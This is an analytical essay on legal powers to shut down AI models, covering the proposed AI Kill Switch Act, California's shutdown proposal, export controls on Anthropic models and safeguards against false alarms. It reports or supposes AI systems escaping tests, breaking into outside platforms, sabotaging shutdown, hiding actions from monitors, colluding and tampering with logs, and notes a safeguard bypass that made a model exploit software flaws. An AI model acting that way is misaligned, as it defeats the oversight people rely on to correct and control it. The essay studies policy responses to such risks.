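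The Defense Production Act is more useful for making a company do something than for making it stop. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the act's information-gathering power to require reports from companies training models above the computing threshold that California later adopted. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An official could also use the act to have the government's orders for chips or computing time filled first, which might leave a developer short of both. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it.

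Section 706 descends from the Radio Act of 1912 and still contains that law's phrase "public peril or disaster". Its powers over wire communication require at least a threat of war. The definition of wire communication includes equipment and services "incidental" to sending a message, so the government could argue that the section covers a data centre's connections. Cutting them would keep customers from using a model and stop the model from reaching outside computers over those lines. The model could still run inside the building, and every other business using the building would also lose its connection.

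### The energy emergency

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump declared a national energy emergency. He said the country's energy supply was far too small and that demand from new technology would make the shortage worse. Demand for electricity was growing after many flat years, partly because of data centres. But the United States was producing more oil and gas than ever, and the order's definition of energy left out wind and solar, which makes little sense if the danger is a shortage of electricity. In February 2025, the Senate rejected a resolution to end the emergency by 52 votes to 47.

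The orders that kept power plants open relied on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, not on this declaration. Under that section, the energy secretary can require a plant to run after finding an emergency, such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of electricity. On 23 May 2025, eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, Energy Secretary Chris Wright used this power to keep it open. A week later he did the same for two generating units at Eddystone, near Philadelphia.

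The evidence for the two orders differed. Michigan's chief utility regulator said there was no energy emergency in the state or its regional grid, while the grid operator that covers Pennsylvania supported the Eddystone order. Orders that conflict with environmental rules can last at most 90 days, but Wright renewed the Campbell order in August and again in November. By the end of September, running the Campbell plant had cost its owner about $80 million more than it brought in.

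In April 2025 Trump cited AI data centres as part of the justification for an order telling the energy department to speed up its use of section 202(c). That July the department warned that blackouts could become 100 times more common by 2030 if plants closed on schedule. According to its model, keeping all of those plants open would limit the increase to 34-fold. Critics objected that the department had left out new plants at earlier stages of planning, which made the future shortage look larger.

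A heat wave is a more typical reason for an emergency order, such as the one Energy Secretary Wright announced in July 2026 to reduce the risk of blackouts (Department of Energy, *Energy Secretary Secures Grid Across 17 States Amid Period of Hot Weather*, 2026). The January 2025 declaration looks more like an amplified crisis. Growing demand was a real problem, but Trump overstated the shortage and used it to favour fuels he already wanted to promote.

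### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Officials can also put heavy pressure on an AI company without declaring an emergency. The Pentagon did this in February 2026, when Anthropic would not drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude on his terms. He also threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would drive it out of military contracts. Anthropic pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that the company was a security risk.

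Hegseth chose the label under a law meant for cases where an adversary might sabotage a military system through its suppliers. Officials had previously used such powers against foreign companies. According to a post under Techdirt's *administrative procedure act* heading, the government ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military.

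Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California suspended these measures in March. In August the court ruled for the company on most of its claims, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, acted arbitrarily, and denied the company the hearing it was owed before the penalties took effect. The court cancelled the measures and permanently barred the government from enforcing them. In Anthropic's parallel case in Washington, an appeals court refused in April to suspend a related designation under a different procurement law while it considered the challenge.

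The Commerce Department came closer to shutting down a model in June. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the department placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it find and exploit software flaws. The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

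Export controls do not normally require a declared emergency, so this episode weakens the claim that the government has no way to stop a model. It also supports the case for a purpose-built law, because officials used a rule aimed at some users to take two models away from all of them, without anyone having to decide whether a complete shutdown was justified.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. By October the bill had gained more supporters from both parties, but PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, lists no votes on it. It will die when this Congress ends in early January unless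 both houses pass it first.

The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- unintended behaviour by the system kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
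- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second kind requires any harm. The fourth is so broad that, read literally, it could cover a shopping agent that ignores its instructions and buys something its user never wanted. The bill requires the response to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so a complete shutdown over such a purchase would be unlawful, but the company would still have to obey the order first and challenge it later.

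The bill may also be too narrow, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or prompting it to misbehave, to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the exclusion might cover the best-known loss of control so far. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that an environment is no longer controlled once the model has escaped, but the bill does not define "other structured testing".

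Roll Call linked the bill to the Hugging Face break-in, but the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Lieu and Moran therefore did not come up with the idea in response to that alarm, although the publicity must have helped them.

Only companies that earned at least $500 million from AI in the previous year would be covered, and only for systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power. A company that had built a powerful model but not yet sold anything would be exempt. However, the secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days and every year afterwards, so the department that issues shutdown orders would also decide who is subject to them.

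A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. At the maximum rate, the smallest company covered would owe a full year's AI revenue in 25 days. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $137 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to switch off its main product. The attorney general's power to seek a court order may therefore matter more than the fine.

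### The other proposals

In November, three members of the House released the outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, which had become a discussion draft by 4 December (Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised version of the FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the testing of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR goes furthest by requiring approval before any advanced model is released. Hashim, Irwin and Ford say this would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law, which suggests that officials already have considerable control without a statute.

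These bills would set up permanent regulation, whereas the Kill Switch Act is closer to a pure emergency power. A regulator that had already tested a model would know more about it when someone raised an alarm. It could also stop a release over a suspected danger, while the Kill Switch Act can be used only after an incident has happened.

California's proposal began with *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed in September. He cited recent apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products and recent cases of AI agents defeating companies' security measures, sometimes by working together. The resulting November report recommends that companies prepare tested procedures for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. A shutdown order would take effect before a court reviewed it. The state would also gain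 the power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

In the announcement, the Governor of California justifies these powers by citing "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped from tests and exploited flaws on outside platforms. The announcement does not list the incidents, so readers cannot tell how they were counted. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, could count as one incident, or as about 700 if each agent is counted separately. "Dozens" may be correct, but it is a weak basis for a new power until the state publishes its list.

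A state shutdown order could have worldwide effects, because switching off a model at its developer would cut off users everywhere. According to Newsom's executive order, 32 of the world's 50 top private AI companies are in California.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | How long it lasts | Review | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | No limit | Petition to the secretary, then a federal appeals court; a petition does not pause the order | Up to $20 million a day |
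| SAFE AI Act, draft | A model judged dangerous | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Not final | Not final | Not final |
| California's proposal | An emergency, not yet defined | The state | For the legislature to set | Courts, after the order takes effect | For the legislature to set |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | A threat of serious damage to people, the environment or security | Ministers | 30 days, or about a week without Parliament's approval | Parliament and the courts | Up to three months in prison, or a fine |

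Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on a risk-management site, objects that the November proposals assume somebody will recognise an imminent catastrophe but don't specify what evidence would show that one is imminent. This is a fair criticism of California's plan, but less so of the Kill Switch Act, which defines its trigger, though loosely.

California's governor can already proclaim an emergency over "extreme peril" to people or property, and the law names cyberterrorism as a possible cause. The governor may then commandeer private property in return for compensation. A governor could try to use this power against a data centre, but the company would probably argue that the law lets the state use a building, not switch off a product.

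The shutdown power itself needs a new statute. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* that Newsom plans an executive order so that agencies can start preparing for the new rules before they pass.

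### Why supporters want speed

In Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), supporters want the authority settled before a crisis requires a decision. Improvising in a crisis can go badly, as the June export controls did for Anthropic's American users. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models when something goes wrong. Ensuring that companies can shut models down is a separate problem from deciding who may order it, and probably an easier one for both sides to agree on.

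The strongest reason for keeping an order in force during an appeal is that software can spread faster than an appeal can proceed. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to petition the secretary, who then has five days to answer, and an unanswered petition counts as refused. Suppose the petition did pause the order, and an escaped AI agent was copying itself onto other computers and doubling in number every six hours. One copy would become 256 in two days and about 268 million in seven, if the agent could keep finding computers. Real growth would slow long before that, but even the first two days could make the problem much harder to fix.

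American law already allows this kind of speed in other industries. Federal inspectors can halt a surface mine immediately if it endangers the public, and the Supreme Court upheld that power in 1981 even though the owner gets a hearing only afterwards. When an owner asks for temporary relief, the government must answer within five days, the same limit as in the Kill Switch Act. The government can delay the hearing only when there is a real need to act quickly. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which was about contract terms, a court held that the company should have had its hearing first.

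Neither a fast shutdown order nor a short reporting deadline helps with an incident that nobody has noticed. A company that finds its model attacking somebody will usually want to stop it, so a shutdown order matters most when the company disputes the danger or expects to lose a lot of money by stopping. Officials are also most likely to be acting on contested evidence in those cases. An order to the developer would not stop copies that had already escaped to other people's computers.

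### Britain's general emergency law

The United Kingdom's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 does not mention AI, but its definition of an emergency includes events that threaten serious damage to human welfare by disrupting communications, energy, money or health services. Ministers could act when an emergency is only about to occur, which is earlier than the secretary of homeland security could act under the Kill Switch Act. The monarch normally makes the emergency regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting would risk serious damage.

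Ministers must believe that the regulations are urgently needed and that existing law might be too slow or too weak. The regulations can then do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including the confiscation or destruction of property, but they cannot ban strikes or amend the Human Rights Act. They lapse after 30 days, or seven days after ministers present them to Parliament if both houses have not approved them. Ministers can make new ones.

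The British power is therefore much wider than any of the American shutdown proposals while it lasts, but it is harder to keep in force. The government did not use it even during the COVID-19 pandemic, relying on public health law and a new statute that Parliament passed within days. In an AI emergency, ministers could close a British data centre or order internet providers to block a model, but they would have to ask an American company or the US government to switch off servers in the United States.

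## What limits would stop an emergency power over AI from rewarding a false alarm?

California's officials want the state to be able to switch off a dangerous AI model before a court reviews the order, and have left the legislature to set limits on that power. Good limits would give officials little to gain from a false alarm without slowing the response to a real emergency. Governments have tried most of the obvious limits on other emergency powers, with mixed results.

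The federal government has also restricted AI models with hardly any limits on its power. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours of receiving the Commerce Department's export-control letter on 12 June 2026. The company complained that officials had not specified their security concerns, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government had published neither the order nor the reason for it. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and a legal-technology company sued over it a week later.

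Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that Commerce ended the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns. In July the undersecretary in charge of export controls told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

It is still unclear whether the alarm was justified. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards and made it usable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other companies' public models shared. The process did not require anyone to consult an outside expert, who could have checked much of this by trying the same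 bypass on Fable and its rivals.

### Evidence that an official has to state

One limit is to require officials to write down what has happened, and how they know, before they can use the power. This does little good if a stock phrase is enough. In 2015 President Obama formally found that Venezuela posed an "unusual and extraordinary threat" because he could not impose the sanctions he wanted without that finding. A White House adviser soon said that the wording was a formality. The Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers* argues that many such declarations did not involve a serious threat to the United States.

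A more specific requirement at least gives other people something to check. Commerce's June letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out this mismatch and adds that Commerce never explained which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. The comparison was possible only because Bloomberg had published the letter.

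Canada's Emergencies Act sets a much stricter condition. The cabinet can declare a public order emergency only over a threat that meets the definition in the intelligence service's statute. In February 2022, truckers protesting against pandemic rules blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. The intelligence service concluded that the protests did not meet its definition, but the cabinet declared an emergency anyway, arguing that it could read the same words more broadly. The judge who led the public inquiry reluctantly accepted the cabinet's view in 2023, and a federal court rejected it in 2024. The definition did not stop the government from declaring an emergency, but it let a court judge the decision against a specific legal test instead of a vague claim of danger.

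*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests that developers announce in advance which results on tests of dangerous capabilities would call for a stronger response. Such a trigger would be hard to invent afterwards, because anyone with access to the model could rerun the test. But a shutdown order will usually concern something a model is doing, which a test of its capabilities doesn't show. If officials think a model has escaped, they should have to identify records showing it acting where its developer cannot control it, and explain what serious harm is likely within days and how the order would prevent it. Otherwise, they might switch off the developer's servers while escaped copies kept running elsewhere.

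A list of triggers can also leave out the emergency that actually happens. A legislature could add a general ground for unforeseen dangers and limit orders under it to a day or two.

### A decision-maker with nothing to gain

Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, warns that leaders who want to rule by decree may be unable to resist exploiting or inventing crises. The Roman republic had an early safeguard against this. During a war or serious unrest, a consul could name a dictator, but normally had to choose someone else, who could serve for at most six months. The office served Rome for about three centuries, until Sulla and then Julius Caesar used their armies to take it on their own terms.

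In an AI emergency, one body could certify the facts and another could order the shutdown. Amodei suggested something similar days before the June letter arrived. Rozenshtein quotes him as wanting the government to be able to block models that a third party had assessed as too risky, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

California is already building up a supply of possible certifiers. The governor has ordered agencies to speed up work on two new laws, one on independent organisations that assess AI systems and one creating a state register of AI auditors. But an assessor has a reason to be lenient if the company it assesses picks and pays it. The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes that the government eventually assign an assessor for each area of risk.

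The Office of Emergency Services receives companies' incident reports and also advised on the California report that recommended the shutdown power. Drawing on its experience was sensible, but if the office can also order shutdowns, someone else should certify the facts.

Requiring a second person's approval might not change many decisions. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that countries where an emergency was harder to declare were no less likely to declare one over the pandemic. But those constitutions mostly require consent from politicians, who face the same public pressure. An evaluator who has to examine a model's logs and publish a finding faces different pressures, though one who has built a career on warning about AI may also be biased.

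### Automatic expiry and the Chadha decision

Congress wanted the National Emergencies Act of 1976 to put time limits on presidents' emergency powers, as Gene Healy explained in testimony published by the Cato Institute. The Act required each house to consider every six months whether an emergency should end. It also let the two houses end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president.

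The second of these checks ended because of an unrelated immigration case. Jagdish Rai Chadha, a student born in Kenya, had stayed in the United States after his visa ran out, and an immigration judge allowed him to remain. A statute let either house of Congress overrule such decisions, and in 1975 the House of Representatives overruled this one. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that this was unconstitutional, because a measure that changes people's legal rights must pass both houses and then go to the president, who can veto it. A concurrent resolution to end an emergency does not go to the president, so it had the same flaw.

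Under the old rule, Congress could end a national emergency with the votes of 218 representatives and 51 senators if every member voted. In 1985 Congress replaced that rule with one requiring a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes, so a president can now keep an emergency going with the support of just 34 senators.

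In 2019, President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border after Congress refused him most of the money he wanted for a wall. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Those votes would have been enough before the Chadha decision. But Trump vetoed the resolution, the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him, and the emergency lasted until he left office.

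The Miller Center's *The Evolution and Limits of Friction in Presidentially Declared Emergencies* grants that Congress must now work harder to signal its disagreement. But Congress has not tried very hard. The Brennan Center found that for more than 40 years it completely ignored its duty to hold periodic votes. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* notes a recent exception, when Congress passed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency despite President Biden's opposition, though Biden signed it and had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

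Congress could get around the Chadha problem by reversing the default, so that an emergency ends after a fixed period unless both houses approve it. The ARTICLE ONE Act would have set that period at 30 days. Schmidt writes in *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* that the bill cleared committees in both houses in December 2024 with only one vote against. That session of Congress ended a few weeks later without passing it. Under this rule, 34 friendly senators would no longer be enough to keep an emergency going, because the president would need a majority in each house.

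Expiry dates on emergency powers only work if a court or the public will hold the government to them. Legislatures sometimes renew emergencies too readily. The French parliament extended the state of emergency that followed the Paris attacks of November 2015 six times, and then moved some of its powers into ordinary law. The Fulcrum's *The Quickest Way to Democratic Demise* describes how Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, declared an economic emergency in 2016 and renewed it repeatedly while sidelining the legislature.

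When expiry does work, it can end a response to a real danger. In 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited disaster declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. That August, legislative leaders would not extend the opioid overdose emergency that the governor had been renewing since 2018, so it lapsed while people were still dying of overdoses.

Pennsylvania was one of many states rethinking these powers. Reason reports that legislators in 45 states proposed more than 300 limits on governors' emergency powers in 2021. Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, calls the resulting laws a "shortsighted and constitutionally suspect overcorrection".

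A shutdown order could expire sooner than most emergency powers without much harm, because the state would lose only the emergency procedure. If the model were still dangerous after a week, a regulator could ask for a longer restriction through an ordinary hearing.

### Rising majorities

Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a stronger kind of expiry in *The Emergency Constitution*, a 2004 article about terrorism. The president could act alone for a week or two, until Congress had time to vote. A simple majority could then keep the emergency going for two months. The next two months would need 60 percent of the vote, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent. The opposition would also hold most of the seats on the committees overseeing the emergency.

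The rising thresholds are supposed to make the government eventually win over its opponents, but this can take a while in a legislature dominated by one party. In 2026, Democrats held about three-quarters of the seats in both houses of California's legislature, so they could meet the 60 and 70 percent thresholds alone and would need Republican votes only after about six months.

Section 37 of South Africa's constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for at most three months at a time. A majority of the Assembly's members can approve the first extension, but every later one needs 60 percent after a public debate. Any competent court may rule on whether the emergency is valid.

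South Africa has never declared an emergency under these rules. When the pandemic arrived in March 2020, the government declared a national state of disaster under an ordinary 2002 statute, which let a minister extend it month by month without a vote in parliament. It lasted 750 days. In 2023 the government used the same statute for an electricity shortage. Using the statute was lawful, and in some ways restrained, because a state of disaster gives ministers less power to suspend rights than a state of emergency does. But it also meant that the government didn't need a 60 percent vote in parliament.

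American officials would have similar alternatives. If Congress passed a carefully limited shutdown law, the Commerce Department could still send a company another export-control letter. Congress could try to prevent this by making the new law the only way to order an American developer to shut down a model. Congress set a similar rule for national security wiretaps in 1978, but after the September 2001 attacks President Bush had the NSA listen to some calls without the court orders the law required. California's legislature cannot limit what federal officials do.

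Requiring a larger majority each time an emergency order is renewed suits a war better than an AI shutdown. Most arguments over whether a model has escaped should be settled within days, long before renewal would require a 60 percent vote, and a danger that lasts for months needs ordinary regulation. A determined minority could also end a justified order by voting against its renewal.

### Fast court review

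Courts can be too slow to affect an emergency. The U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention banned many evictions in September 2020 because of the pandemic and repeatedly extended the ban, as Townhall (2023) recounts. The Supreme Court ruled against the ban almost a year later. But courts can also rule within weeks. In April 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. A district judge ruled against him after three weeks, and the Supreme Court did so after eight.

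Even three weeks is longer than Anthropic's models were offline in June. The law on national security wiretaps is a closer model for an emergency power over AI. In an emergency, the attorney general can start a wiretap immediately but must apply to a special court within seven days. If the judge refuses, the wiretap must stop, and the government generally cannot use what it collected as evidence. This lets the government act before a judge rules, but reduces what it can gain from a baseless emergency.

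That court usually hears only the government's side. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The judges had approved every application. A hearing on an AI shutdown should therefore include the developer, even if it can't see a few secret documents.

Judges also tend to defer to agencies on technical and security questions. Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin argue that reform needs both new legislation and judges who don't defer (summarized in *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). Judges would find it easier not to defer if they had an independent evaluator's report to compare with the agency's. ARI also wants prompt judicial review of emergency orders. Scholars writing in Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, have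 proposed a test for courts to apply to emergency measures, but they intend it for countries that already have active courts and clear sunset clauses.

### Audits and penalties

Canada's law also requires the government to begin an inquiry within 60 days of an emergency ending and to give parliament a report within 360 days. After the 2022 protests, the prime minister, senior police officers and intelligence officials all testified, mostly in public. The public learned that the protests had not met the intelligence service's own definition of a threat, and that its director had still advised the prime minister to declare the emergency. These facts came out within a year, whereas the truth about the Tonkin intercepts took 41 years.

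An audit of an AI shutdown should publish the official's original statement of evidence beside what investigators later found, leaving out details that would help someone repeat an attack. The audit would come too late to save the company any money, and officials might already have gained the new powers they wanted. The legislature could reduce the risk of officials keeping those powers by agreeing not to make a temporary power permanent until it has read the audit.

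Ackerman proposed compensating people whom the government detained by mistake. A state could similarly compensate a developer when the reason for a shutdown proves false. If the money came from the agency's own budget, officials would check reports more carefully, but they might also hesitate to act on a true one because of the cost. Using general state funds would be safer but would deter false alarms less.

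Anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to the federal government can already go to prison for up to five years. Kevin Clinesmith, an FBI lawyer, pleaded guilty to altering an email that the bureau relied on in one of the Carter Page surveillance applications, and received a year's probation. Prosecutors had a good case because they could compare the altered email with the original.

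Senior officials speaking from memory are much harder to convict. In March 2013 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Edward Snowden's documents soon showed that it did. Clapper said he had been thinking of a different programme, and nobody prosecuted him. Requiring officials to sign a specific statement of evidence would at least give investigators a document to check, like Clinesmith's email.

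### A false report, followed step by step

In a hypothetical case, a cloud company tells a state agency that a model has copied itself onto rented servers. In fact, one of the developer's engineers put the copy there for a planned test and booked the servers under an unfamiliar project name. The agency orders the developer to switch the model off everywhere, which costs the developer and its customers $2 million an hour.

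Suppose also that California enacts its November proposal without adding limits, and that the agency takes 18 days to review its order, the same length of time that Commerce's controls lasted. In the alternative design, the order takes effect just as fast, but officials must first state their evidence. An independent evaluator must report within 24 hours, and a judge must hear any remaining dispute within 72 hours. The order expires after seven days unless the legislature extends it.

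| Time since the shutdown | Harm so far | California's proposal with no added limits | With the added limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before it | None | An official could phone the developer but doesn't have to | The official must record the developer's explanation, which might reveal the mistake |
| 3 hours | $6 million | Engineers find the booking and tell the agency | Engineers tell the agency and the evaluator |
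| 24 hours | $48 million | The agency is still reviewing its own order | The evaluator confirms the booking with the cloud company, and the order ends |
| 72 hours | $144 million | A judge may agree to an urgent hearing | A judge would have heard both sides if the evaluator had been unsure |
| 7 days | $336 million | The order stays in force | The order would have expired without a vote |
| 18 days | $864 million | The agency finishes its review and lifts the order | |

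The developer's engineers discover the mistake after three hours in both designs. Under California's proposal, they then have to convince the agency that made the mistake, or find a judge willing to act quickly. The added limits save $816 million in this example, mostly because they require someone outside the agency to listen to the engineers on the first day.

They also reduce what the agency can gain politically. In 18 days, an official could tell a legislative committee about the escaped model and ask for a permanent power, much as Langevin used the Illinois water pump to argue for his bill before investigators had visited the plant. One day is hardly enough time to schedule the hearing. If somebody at the agency had known about the booking all along, the signed statement would also be evidence of a lie.

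### The same order when the report is true

Now suppose the model really is out of control. It is still running on its developer's computers, but it is breaking into another company every three hours, and switching it off would stop the attacks. Waiting for the evaluator's approval would allow eight more break-ins, and waiting 72 hours for a judge would allow 24. This is a strong case for letting the agency act before a court can. The checks should therefore start when the agency issues the order and run while the model is off.

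Even then, the limits have a cost when an alarm is true. Suppose writing the statement takes an hour, during which a third of a break-in occurs on average. The evaluator might also miss the attack, perhaps because the model has tampered with its logs. If the evaluator misses one true attack in ten and nobody notices for a day, each miss allows eight more break-ins, or an average of 0.8 per true alarm. At $50 million per break-in, the limits cost about $57 million for each true alarm. They save $816 million for each false one, so they are worth having unless true alarms outnumber false ones by more than about 14 to 1.

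A more dangerous model reverses that result. If wrongly lifting the order would lead to $100 billion of damage, a one-in-ten chance of that mistake costs $10 billion on average. False alarms would have to outnumber true ones by about 12 to 1 for the limits to be worth it.

A fairly small change would fix this. The order should end after 24 hours only if the evaluator finds an innocent explanation, such as the engineer's booking. If the evaluator merely fails to confirm the escape, the order should stay in force until the judge has heard the case. The false alarm in the example would still end on the first day, and the order would not lapse just because a model had hidden the evidence of its escape. False alarms with no clear explanation would last longer, though, and the judge would still have to decide some cases on poor evidence.

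### Would the limits hold?

Some critics object to creating the power at all. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, warns in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026) that fear of an AI catastrophe could normalise the use of emergency powers before any emergency occurs. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), he and Lisa Klaassen add that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would switch off and when it would be justified. They also cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. An official who announced an AI emergency would therefore have a receptive audience. A lecture published by LawAI predicts that AI crises will expand the president's emergency powers.

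Frazier's warning is strongest against triggers based on what a model might do someday. Senator Sanders had already declared an AI emergency over future job losses, though without legal effect. If a high score on a dangerous-capability test counted as an emergency, the emergency could become permanent, because new models keep getting more capable. An ordinary regulator should handle test scores. The warning is much weaker against an order to stop an attack that is already happening. Cases where an attack seems imminent fall in between, but a brief order based on stated evidence still seems better for them than having officials improvise with export law again.

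Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors at Chicago and Harvard, doubt that legal limits restrain the executive much in any crisis. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007) and *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that legislators and judges defer because they know they lack the executive's information and speed. They also argue that limits written beforehand are either too vague to bind or so strict that officials ignore them. In their view, the real restraint on a president is politics, because presidents need the public's trust and worry about the next election. They also reject the ratchet theory and think that emergency powers usually recede when the danger does.

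Much of the evidence fits Posner and Vermeule's account. Congress skipped its emergency votes for four decades, and South Africa's government chose the statute with fewer checks. The Brennan Center judged that the weak American system had produced "remarkably few abuses", which suggests that something besides the law was restraining presidents. But Truman gave the steel mills back the day he lost in court, and a judge cancelled the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. Posner and Vermeule could reply that Truman was already unpopular. They would have more trouble explaining Bjørnskov and Voigt's finding that countries returned to normal more slowly when their constitutions gave the executive more emergency power.

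Automatic expiry holds up best against Posner and Vermeule's argument. It ends a power even if a tired or frightened legislature does nothing, whereas under the National Emergencies Act inaction lets the power continue. The requirement to state evidence also holds up, because it takes an hour at most to meet and the statement is still useful years later, even if judges defer at first. Posner and Vermeule also think leaders can gain credibility by submitting to an outside check, which gives a president a reason to accept an independent evaluator. A president who was lying would have less reason to accept one, so the law should make the check compulsory.

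Court review is still partly useful as a backup when the evaluator and the agency disagree. It is less likely to work if the agency has secret evidence that nobody else in the courtroom can answer. Rising majority requirements and criminal penalties do less against a false AI alarm, because the majority requirements take effect too late and the penalties require proof of a lie. All of these limits could fail if officials can use another law instead. Preventing the use of export controls to force a domestic shutdown may matter as much as anything in the shutdown law itself, though an administration that thought the danger was real would resist losing that option.
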